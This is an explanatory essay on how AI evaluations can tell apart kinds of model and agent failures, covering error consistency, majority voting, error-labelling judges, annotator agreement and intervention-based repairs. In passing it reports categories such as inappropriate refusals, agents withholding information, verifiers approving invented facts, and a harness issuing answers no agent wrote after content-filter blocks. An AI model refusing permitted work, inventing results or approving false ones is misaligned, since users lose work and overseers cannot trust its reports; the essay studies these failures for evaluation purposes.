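Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time.

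The table gives a simple case in which the model chooses either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. It uses squared error, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

| Runs with the right answer | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 1.40 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

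A model can have high incoherence and still be reliable. The model in the last row is nearly always right, and almost all of its small remaining error is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, based on the probabilities models gave to the possible answers, but they got similar results with squared error.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually with at least 30 runs of each. On every type of task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

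As Qwen3 models grew from the smallest to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance.

The result for easy questions agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding that self-consistent errors persist as models grow. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate what causes the inconsistency, and they tested models from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

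### When a majority vote helps

If a model's errors are inconsistent, running it several times and taking the most common answer can remove many of them. Suppose each run has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. With five runs, the majority is right if at least three are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

Taking the majority vote of five answers raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. But if the model makes the same error every time, all five votes go to the same wrong answer. If it is right only 30% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting lowers its accuracy to 16.3%.

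A benchmark score of 70% doesn't show which of these cases applies. The next table gives three ways a model could reach it.

| How the model scores 70% | One run | Five votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a 70% chance on every question | 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| It always fails 20% of the questions and has an 87.5% chance on the rest | 70% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| It always fails 30% of the questions and always answers the rest correctly | 70% | 70% | 70% |

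In the second row, no number of votes can raise accuracy above 80%. To find out which row describes a model, a developer has to run each question several times and record the results separately.

The right answer can win a vote with less than half of the votes, as long as it is the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and divides the other 60% evenly among three wrong answers, the right answer will usually win a vote over many attempts. Pass@k, by contrast, counts a problem as solved if even one attempt succeeds.

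Hägele and colleagues tested a related method with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging the probabilities from up to 32 runs instead of counting votes. As expected, variance fell in proportion to the number of runs, and bias stayed the same. For the model in the earlier table that is right 70% of the time, averaging five runs would reduce variance from 0.42 to 0.084 but leave bias² at 0.18. The average would still favour the right answer, so choosing the most probable option could correct the error despite the remaining bias.

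Voting is harder to use when a model acts instead of answering a question. The delivery assistant could draft five schedules and compare them before the van leaves, but they may all differ and still use the same false weight limit. Once the driver has gone to the wrong address, the assistant can't repeat the morning's deliveries to compare the results.

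## How an evaluation suite could tell the kinds apart

A benchmark score counts failures, and repeated runs show how consistent they are, but neither gives the cause of a particular failure. To look for the cause, evaluators can have a person or a model read each failed answer and label the error, or they can intervene by rerunning the task with one thing changed. Labelling takes far less work, but each label is a hypothesis that evaluators still need to test with a rerun.

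### From wrong answers to error labels

*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* comes from researchers at IBM Research, Stanford and MIT. ErrorMap is a labelling method, and ErrorAtlas is the set of categories it produced from the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets. The datasets cover areas such as science, competition mathematics, medicine, programming and the use of software tools. The researchers sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and used the open model gpt-oss-120b to analyse them:

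1. The judge model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer, and up to three correct answers from other models.
2. It lists what a correct answer needs, such as a formula or a fact from the text, and notes whether the wrong answer contains each item.
3. It picks out the first major error and labels it in a few words of its own.
4. The model then reads the labels in batches and groups them into categories, which it revises with each batch.
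5. Finally, it assigns every label to a category.

The correct answers from other models help because many datasets supply only a final result, which doesn't show how to reach it.

The first fault in an answer is not always the one that makes it wrong. One sampled problem was to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in their three possible orders. A version of Gemini 2.0 ended its search early, without trying any case where the largest number is 9. It still found all three orders in its working, but gave only one as its final answer. The judge noted both faults and labelled the failure "Incomplete solution set". Only the omission made the answer wrong, because the cases Gemini skipped contain no solutions.

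### Seventeen categories and five kinds

The table places each ErrorAtlas category beside the nearest of the five kinds, with its share of the sampled errors.

| Kind | Nearest ErrorAtlas categories |
|---|---|
| Factual error | Factual error (5.7%) |
| Logic error | Logical reasoning error (9.1%), computation error (8.5%), incomplete reasoning (5.0%), counting error (4.7%), unit conversion error (1.8%) |
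| Attention failure | Missing required element (15.6%), specification misinterpretation (11.5%), answer selection error (4.4%) |
| Planning failure | None |
| Missed insight | None |
| Unclear, or none of the five | Incorrect identification (9.0%), output formatting error (7.7%), irrelevant content (7.1%), naming or symbol error (3.2%), tool usage error (2.8%), inappropriate refusal (1.4%), false positive detection (1.0%), error detection failure (0.7%) |

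Planning may lack a category because most of the datasets consist of short tasks, which leave little room for a bad plan. Planning failures are easier to find in tests of agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) draws on 27 papers on agents and makes planning one of its six groups of failures.

ErrorMap could in principle detect missed insights, because the judge's input includes correct answers that contain the idea. If other models had solved the chessboard puzzle by colouring the squares, the judge would detect that the failed answer never mentions colours. But it would probably label the failure as incomplete reasoning, which doesn't show whether the model lacked the idea or had it and left it out.

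The other matches are loose too. In one question, Stalin argues that Russia suffered "continual beatings" because it was backward, and the model must say which later decision in Soviet foreign policy this argument supports. DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik instead of the creation of the Warsaw Pact, a military alliance. ErrorAtlas counts this as a misinterpretation. The model may have overlooked the words "foreign policy", which would be an attention failure, or read them and made a bad inference. In another case, a model applied a formula for planes in general position to planes that were not. ErrorAtlas counts this as a computation error, but the model used a rule whose conditions were not met, which is a logic error.

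### How stable the labels are

| What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of failures that the categories cover | 95.2% |
| Whether a second model accepts the judge's explanation of a failure | Accepted in 91.1% of cases |
| Whether the second model prefers the assigned label to a random other one | Preferred in 92% of cases |
| Whether reworded instructions produce the same label | Average similarity of 53%; a different error in 25 of 100 cases |
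| Whether a larger sample and reworded instructions produce the same categories | 88% precision, 88% recall |
| Whether a smaller sample and a smaller model produce the same categories | 100% precision, 52% recall |

In the last two rows, precision is the share of the new categories that match an original one, and recall is the share of the original categories that reappear. The rebuild from the smaller sample lost nearly half of the original categories, including factual error.

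The two accuracy figures, 91.1% and 92%, are weaker than they look. Both rely on another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, and neither involves a rerun. Choosing between the assigned label and a random one is also easy, since guessing would be right half the time and the random label will often be absurd.

The 91.1% is also hard to reconcile with the 25 cases in 100 where reworded instructions led the judge to a different error. If each failure had exactly one correct label and both sets of instructions worked equally well, at most one of the two labels could be right in each of those cases, so average accuracy couldn't exceed 87.5%. Either some failures have several correct labels or the second model accepted some wrong explanations, and both seem likely. The researchers acknowledge that one mistake can reflect several problems. For example, a model that writes that messenger RNA carries amino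 acids to the ribosome may have the fact wrong or may have confused the roles of two molecules.

Labels are more reliable for comparing two models, as long as the judge mislabels both models' errors in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash on a group of five benchmarks, and judging by the labels, much of the difference came from fewer computation errors and less incomplete reasoning. A developer who had tried to improve something else would learn that the changes had an unexpected effect.

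### What agreement between annotators proves

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several agents work together, such as simulated software companies. Annotators read records of more than 150 runs and developed a list of 14 failure modes, called MAST. These include repeating a step, withholding information from another agent, and verifying a result incorrectly.

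To test whether different people apply the labels in the same way, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators read 100 failed runs and each reports repeated steps in 20. They both say yes for 15 runs and no for 75, so they agree on 90%. If they had answered at random with the same frequencies, they would have agreed on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

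Three annotators began with a kappa of only 0.24, then redefined, split and merged failure modes until they reached 0.88. A judge based on OpenAI's o1 model had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts. On systems and benchmarks not used to develop the list, agreement was 0.79. With the frequencies in the example above, that would mean the same answer for 93% of runs.

High agreement shows that annotators apply a label consistently, but not that the label identifies the cause, because annotators who read the same record can miss the same thing. If the harness had deleted the email about Station Road before the model saw it, two annotators who saw only the full thread would both mislabel the wrong address as an attention failure, and their kappa could be 1. Clearer definitions raised kappa from 0.24 to 0.88, but they added no evidence about why a run failed.

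Many of the MAST labels also describe symptoms. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to trace 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered. In the 44 runs labelled "incorrect verification", the original fault was a wrong decision in 16, an invented fact or result in 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a faulty task description in 2. In all 44, a verifier had approved something it should have rejected, but a developer would need different repairs for an invented fact and a misread observation. People had separately marked the step they considered decisive in 88 of the 95 runs, and Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of these. The researchers had not yet had people annotate a sample of runs to check the kinds of fault Claude assigned.

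### How often judges find the decisive step

Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs, gives judges a more specific task, which is to find the decisive step that people marked in each run. Correcting that step would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent responsible is easier, because an agent may act many times in one run.

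*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models at first found the decisive step in fewer than 10% of runs. Numbering the steps and adding a summary of the annotators' instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of the collection from 6% to 24%. *FALAT* (2026), which traces how later steps depend on earlier ones, found the decisive step in 46.0% of the runs by automatically assembled teams of agents and in 29.1% of the runs by a hand-designed system, which are harder. An earlier method reached 37.3% and 17.0%, respectively.

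Errors in the labels account for some of the low scores. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own error. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the certain cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, though these are small samples. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also reports that labels for single steps are expensive and often ambiguous.

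Some of the runs also ended because of the software. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the text of the 58 hand-designed runs and found that in 26, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. Some of these runs might have failed anyway, but a judge that matches the annotators' labels isn't necessarily finding the cause of the failure.

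Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by introducing the fault themselves. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) took successful runs by an agent that answers questions through a series of searches. They replaced or added to the results of one search, for example with irrelevant documents, and let the agent continue. The agent usually recovered. When it didn't, a judge model was given the correct answer and had to identify the altered search.

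The judge correctly identified the faulty search in 26% of failures when the fault was in the first search, 25% when it was in the second and 43% when it was in the third. In a run of three searches, guessing would be right about a third of the time. The judge also picked the third search in a third of the failures whose fault was in the first or second, so its higher score on the third may partly reflect a bias toward late steps. Its accuracy was higher, at 43–57%, when the researchers changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents.

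A simple rule in the same test attributed each failure to the earliest search whose results didn't contain the answer. It correctly identified 91% of the faults in the first search but none in later searches, because it picked the first search in 96% of all failures. If the researchers had planted faults only in the first search, the rule would have looked very accurate.

Better tools may improve these results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, in which a model writes rules that a correct run should satisfy and checks every step against them before a judge gives a verdict. Even if judges become more accurate, their verdicts will still be predictions about what would happen if someone corrected the step.

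### Repairs as tests

Ma and colleagues test such predictions with DoVer, a system that divides a failed run into separate attempts and has a model guess what went wrong in each. DoVer then edits the plan or an instruction at the suspected error and runs the rest three times. The guess counts as validated if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents carry out the change in at least two reruns but make little or no progress.

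On web research tasks from Who&When, DoVer validated 15–16% of its guesses and refuted 14–21%. Another 58–67% were inconclusive, largely because the agents didn't carry out the change. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the end of a web page, but the agent could only scroll one screen at a time. After the researchers added a tool for this and fixed the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases, whose diagnoses had been impossible to test before.

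Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, diagnose failures in agents that search for documents and reason about them. Their system asks a fixed series of questions and chooses the repair accordingly:

1. Is the answer correct but in the wrong format? If so, the system rewrites only the answer.
2. If not, do the retrieved documents contain enough to answer the question? If so, it keeps the documents and redoes the reasoning from the first faulty step.
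3. If they don't, was the search query sensible? If so, it rewords the query and retrieves more documents. If the query was misguided, it makes a new plan from that point.

This order avoids blaming a model's reasoning when the model never received the information it needed. But it doesn't separate all five kinds of failure. If the documents were sufficient but the answer was wrong, the model may have misread them or drawn an invalid inference. A misguided query may come from a false belief or a bad plan.

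Doctor-RAG repaired 12–23% of failures, depending on the agent and model, while rerunning the task unchanged repaired 7–17%. In the closest comparison, the figures were 19.8% and 16.6%, so a successful repair is weak evidence for the diagnosis unless the evaluator knows how often a rerun succeeds. Each failure received only the repair for its diagnosed type. Testing the diagnosis would require trying the other repairs too, because rewording the query might work just as well as making a new plan.

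### A procedure for the five kinds

A combined procedure starts by checking the harness, the software that runs the model on the test. Evaluators save the exact text the model receives at each step. They check that the software hasn't removed anything the model needs, that the tools work, and that the model wrote the answer being marked. If a failure disappears after they fix the software, the model wasn't the cause. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows how much these checks can matter.

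They then rerun each remaining failed task unchanged, perhaps ten times, to measure how often the model succeeds anyway. Next, they make each of the following changes separately to the original task.

| Change | In the delivery example | What the change must not reveal | Kind that a repair suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the facts | State that the bridge's limit is five tonnes | Another route | Factual error |
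| Shorten the input | Keep only the emails needed for the round, including both of the customer's addresses | Which address is current | Attention failure |
| Check each step | Point out that the garden centre's closing time doesn't follow from the emails | The true closing time | Logic error |
| Supply the plan | Give a workable order of stops | Facts or ideas that the assistant lacks | Planning failure |
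| Give the key idea | Suggest looking for customers at the same premises | The order of stops | Missed insight |

Some tasks need fewer changes. For example, a running-sum task already supplies the facts and the plan, so only the input and the steps remain to test.

As with graded hints, each addition needs a control of the same length, position and tone. The control for the bridge's weight limit could be the year the bridge opened, and the control for a step check could be a request to reconsider a sound step. The shortened version adds no text, so the evaluators compare it with the unchanged runs.

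A change counts as a repair only if the model succeeds clearly more often with it than with the control. Three reruns are too few to establish this. If a model has a 30% chance of success without help, at least two of three reruns will succeed about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). If the evaluators instead require at least eight successes in ten reruns, the same model will meet that requirement without help less than 0.2% of the time. The evaluators should also check whether the model used the added information. If it ignored the bridge's true limit, the failed rerun doesn't rule out a factual error.

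### One hundred failures and 108 repairs

Suppose evaluators fix the harness, set aside the tasks that usually succeed on a rerun, and then apply this procedure to 100 remaining failures, trying each change alone.

| Changes that repair the failure | Number of failures |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 14 |
| Shorter input only | 16 |
| Step check only | 12 |
| Plan only | 18 |
| Key idea only | 8 |
| Either facts or step check | 6 |
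| Either shorter input or step check | 4 |
| Either plan or key idea | 10 |
| None of the five | 12 |

Twenty failures have two possible repairs. For example, if a proof about delivery routes relies on an unproved bound, giving the model the bound as an established fact could repair it. Pointing out that the step has no support could also work, if the model then manages to prove the bound. In the delivery round, a workable order of stops may put the two Corn Street customers together, so giving the model that plan also gives it the idea.

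Facts repair 20 failures, shorter input 20, step checks 22, plans 28 and key ideas 18. These add up to 108 repairs but cover only 88 of the 100 failures, because 20 failures can be repaired by either of two changes and are counted twice.

The total could also be below 100. The 12 failures that no single change repairs may each have two faults. Evaluators can test this by making two changes together. If most failures had two faults, each single change would repair very few of them, even if both faults were common.

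A suite could make the shares add up by trying the changes in a fixed order and crediting only the first one that works, but the shares would then depend on the order.

| Change | All failures it repairs | Credit if facts come first and the idea last | Credit in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Shorter input | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Step check | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| Plan | 28 | 28 | 18 |
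| Key idea | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 108 | 88 | 88 |

Missed insights account for 8% or 18% of the failures, depending on the order, although the model and its answers are the same. Publishing the overlaps avoids this problem and is also more useful to a developer. Plans and key ideas together repair 36 failures, compared with 50 for plans and step checks, because plans and key ideas repair some of the same failures.

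### Leaks, costs and faulty questions

Overlap can also come from a badly designed change that reveals more than it should. Evaluators can measure such leaks by planting known faults. For example, they could take a task that a model usually completes, write a false weight limit into its earlier reasoning and try all five changes. If supplying a plan often repairs the run, the plan is probably compensating for the false limit. This works less well for missed insights, because evaluators can't plant the absence of an idea.

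Restarting a run can repair faults that the evaluators didn't correct. Pothuru and colleagues compared two ways of finding which search had returned an altered fact. Both corrected the results of one search at a time, starting with the first, and stopped as soon as a correction repaired the failure. One method kept all later searches as they were, while the other let the agent redo everything that followed. When the altered fact was in the second search, the method that kept later searches identified it in 59% of failures, compared with only 14% for the method that redid them. Redoing everything after the first search also replaces the faulty second search, which probably explains most of the latter method's mistakes.

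If evaluators correct an early fault but keep the later steps, the answer may stay wrong because a later step still relies on the fault. Correcting that later step may then repair the answer, leading evaluators to mistake it for the source of the fault. Evaluators who instead let the model continue from a changed step should also restart it from the same step without any change, for comparison.

These reruns take many model calls. Running an unchanged version, a single control and five changes ten times each for 100 failures takes 7,000 runs, and each run of an agent may take dozens of calls. Separate controls for each addition would require more runs. By comparison, ErrorAtlas used about 7,200 calls for roughly 7,000 failures and took about three hours. People who know the solutions also have to write the facts, plans and ideas.

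To reduce the number of tests, a suite can label every failure but test only a random sample from each label. Suppose supplying the missing fact repairs 60% of the sampled failures labelled "factual error", compared with 10% for the control. The label is then informative but far from certain. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns mathematics and programming tasks, but avoids reruns for web browsing by having a model predict whether the repaired run would succeed. That prediction is another judgement, so it can't replace a rerun as a test of the judge.

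Faulty questions or answer keys can make both methods give wrong diagnoses. If the key is wrong, as it was for some of Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions, a labelling model that relies on it will look for an error in a sound solution. In an intervention, evaluators may give the model a false "fact" from the same key, then record a repaired factual error when it gives the expected wrong answer. If none of the five changes leads the model to the expected answer, the problem looks hard, but it may have no correct answer. Evaluators therefore have to check the question and the key before diagnosing the model.

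### Predicting repairs on new failures

Evaluators can test the scheme by using it to predict the results of new interventions. They divide the failures into two sets and use the first to estimate how often each intervention repairs each kind of failure. They then label the failures in the second set and predict which interventions will repair them before running the tests. The second set should contain different tasks, and preferably different benchmarks, so that the predictions can't be right merely because the questions resemble those in the first set.

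Suppose supplying facts repairs 20 of 100 new failures. A forecaster who ignores the labels gives every failure a 20% chance of repair. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a repair, 0 otherwise), is

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose the judge labels 25 of the failures as factual errors, and supplying facts repairs 15 of those but only 5 of the other 75. If the forecaster had estimated these rates from the first set, the forecasts would be 60% and about 7%, and the Brier score would fall to 0.107. If supplying facts repaired 20% of each group, the labels would not have improved the forecasts, however well the annotators agreed on them.

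Evaluators can then predict how much a real improvement will help, such as giving the delivery assistant access to the highway authority's records. If supplying facts repaired 20% of past failures, reliable access to the same facts should prevent up to about 20% of similar failures in future. A much smaller gain could mean that the assistant doesn't look up the limit, or that the supplied facts had revealed part of the solution. Cemri and colleagues used their failure labels to redesign multi-agent systems, and report gains such as 15.6% for ChatDev, a simulated software company. Such a gain would be stronger evidence for the diagnosis if evaluators had forecast it before the redesign, because a redesign can also help for reasons the labels don't cover.

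The same forecasts can show whether five kinds are the right number. If merging planning failures and missed insights makes the forecasts about repairs no less accurate, the suite doesn't need to separate them. If attention failures on long inputs respond to different repairs from attention failures on similar-looking emails, the suite may need a sixth kind.
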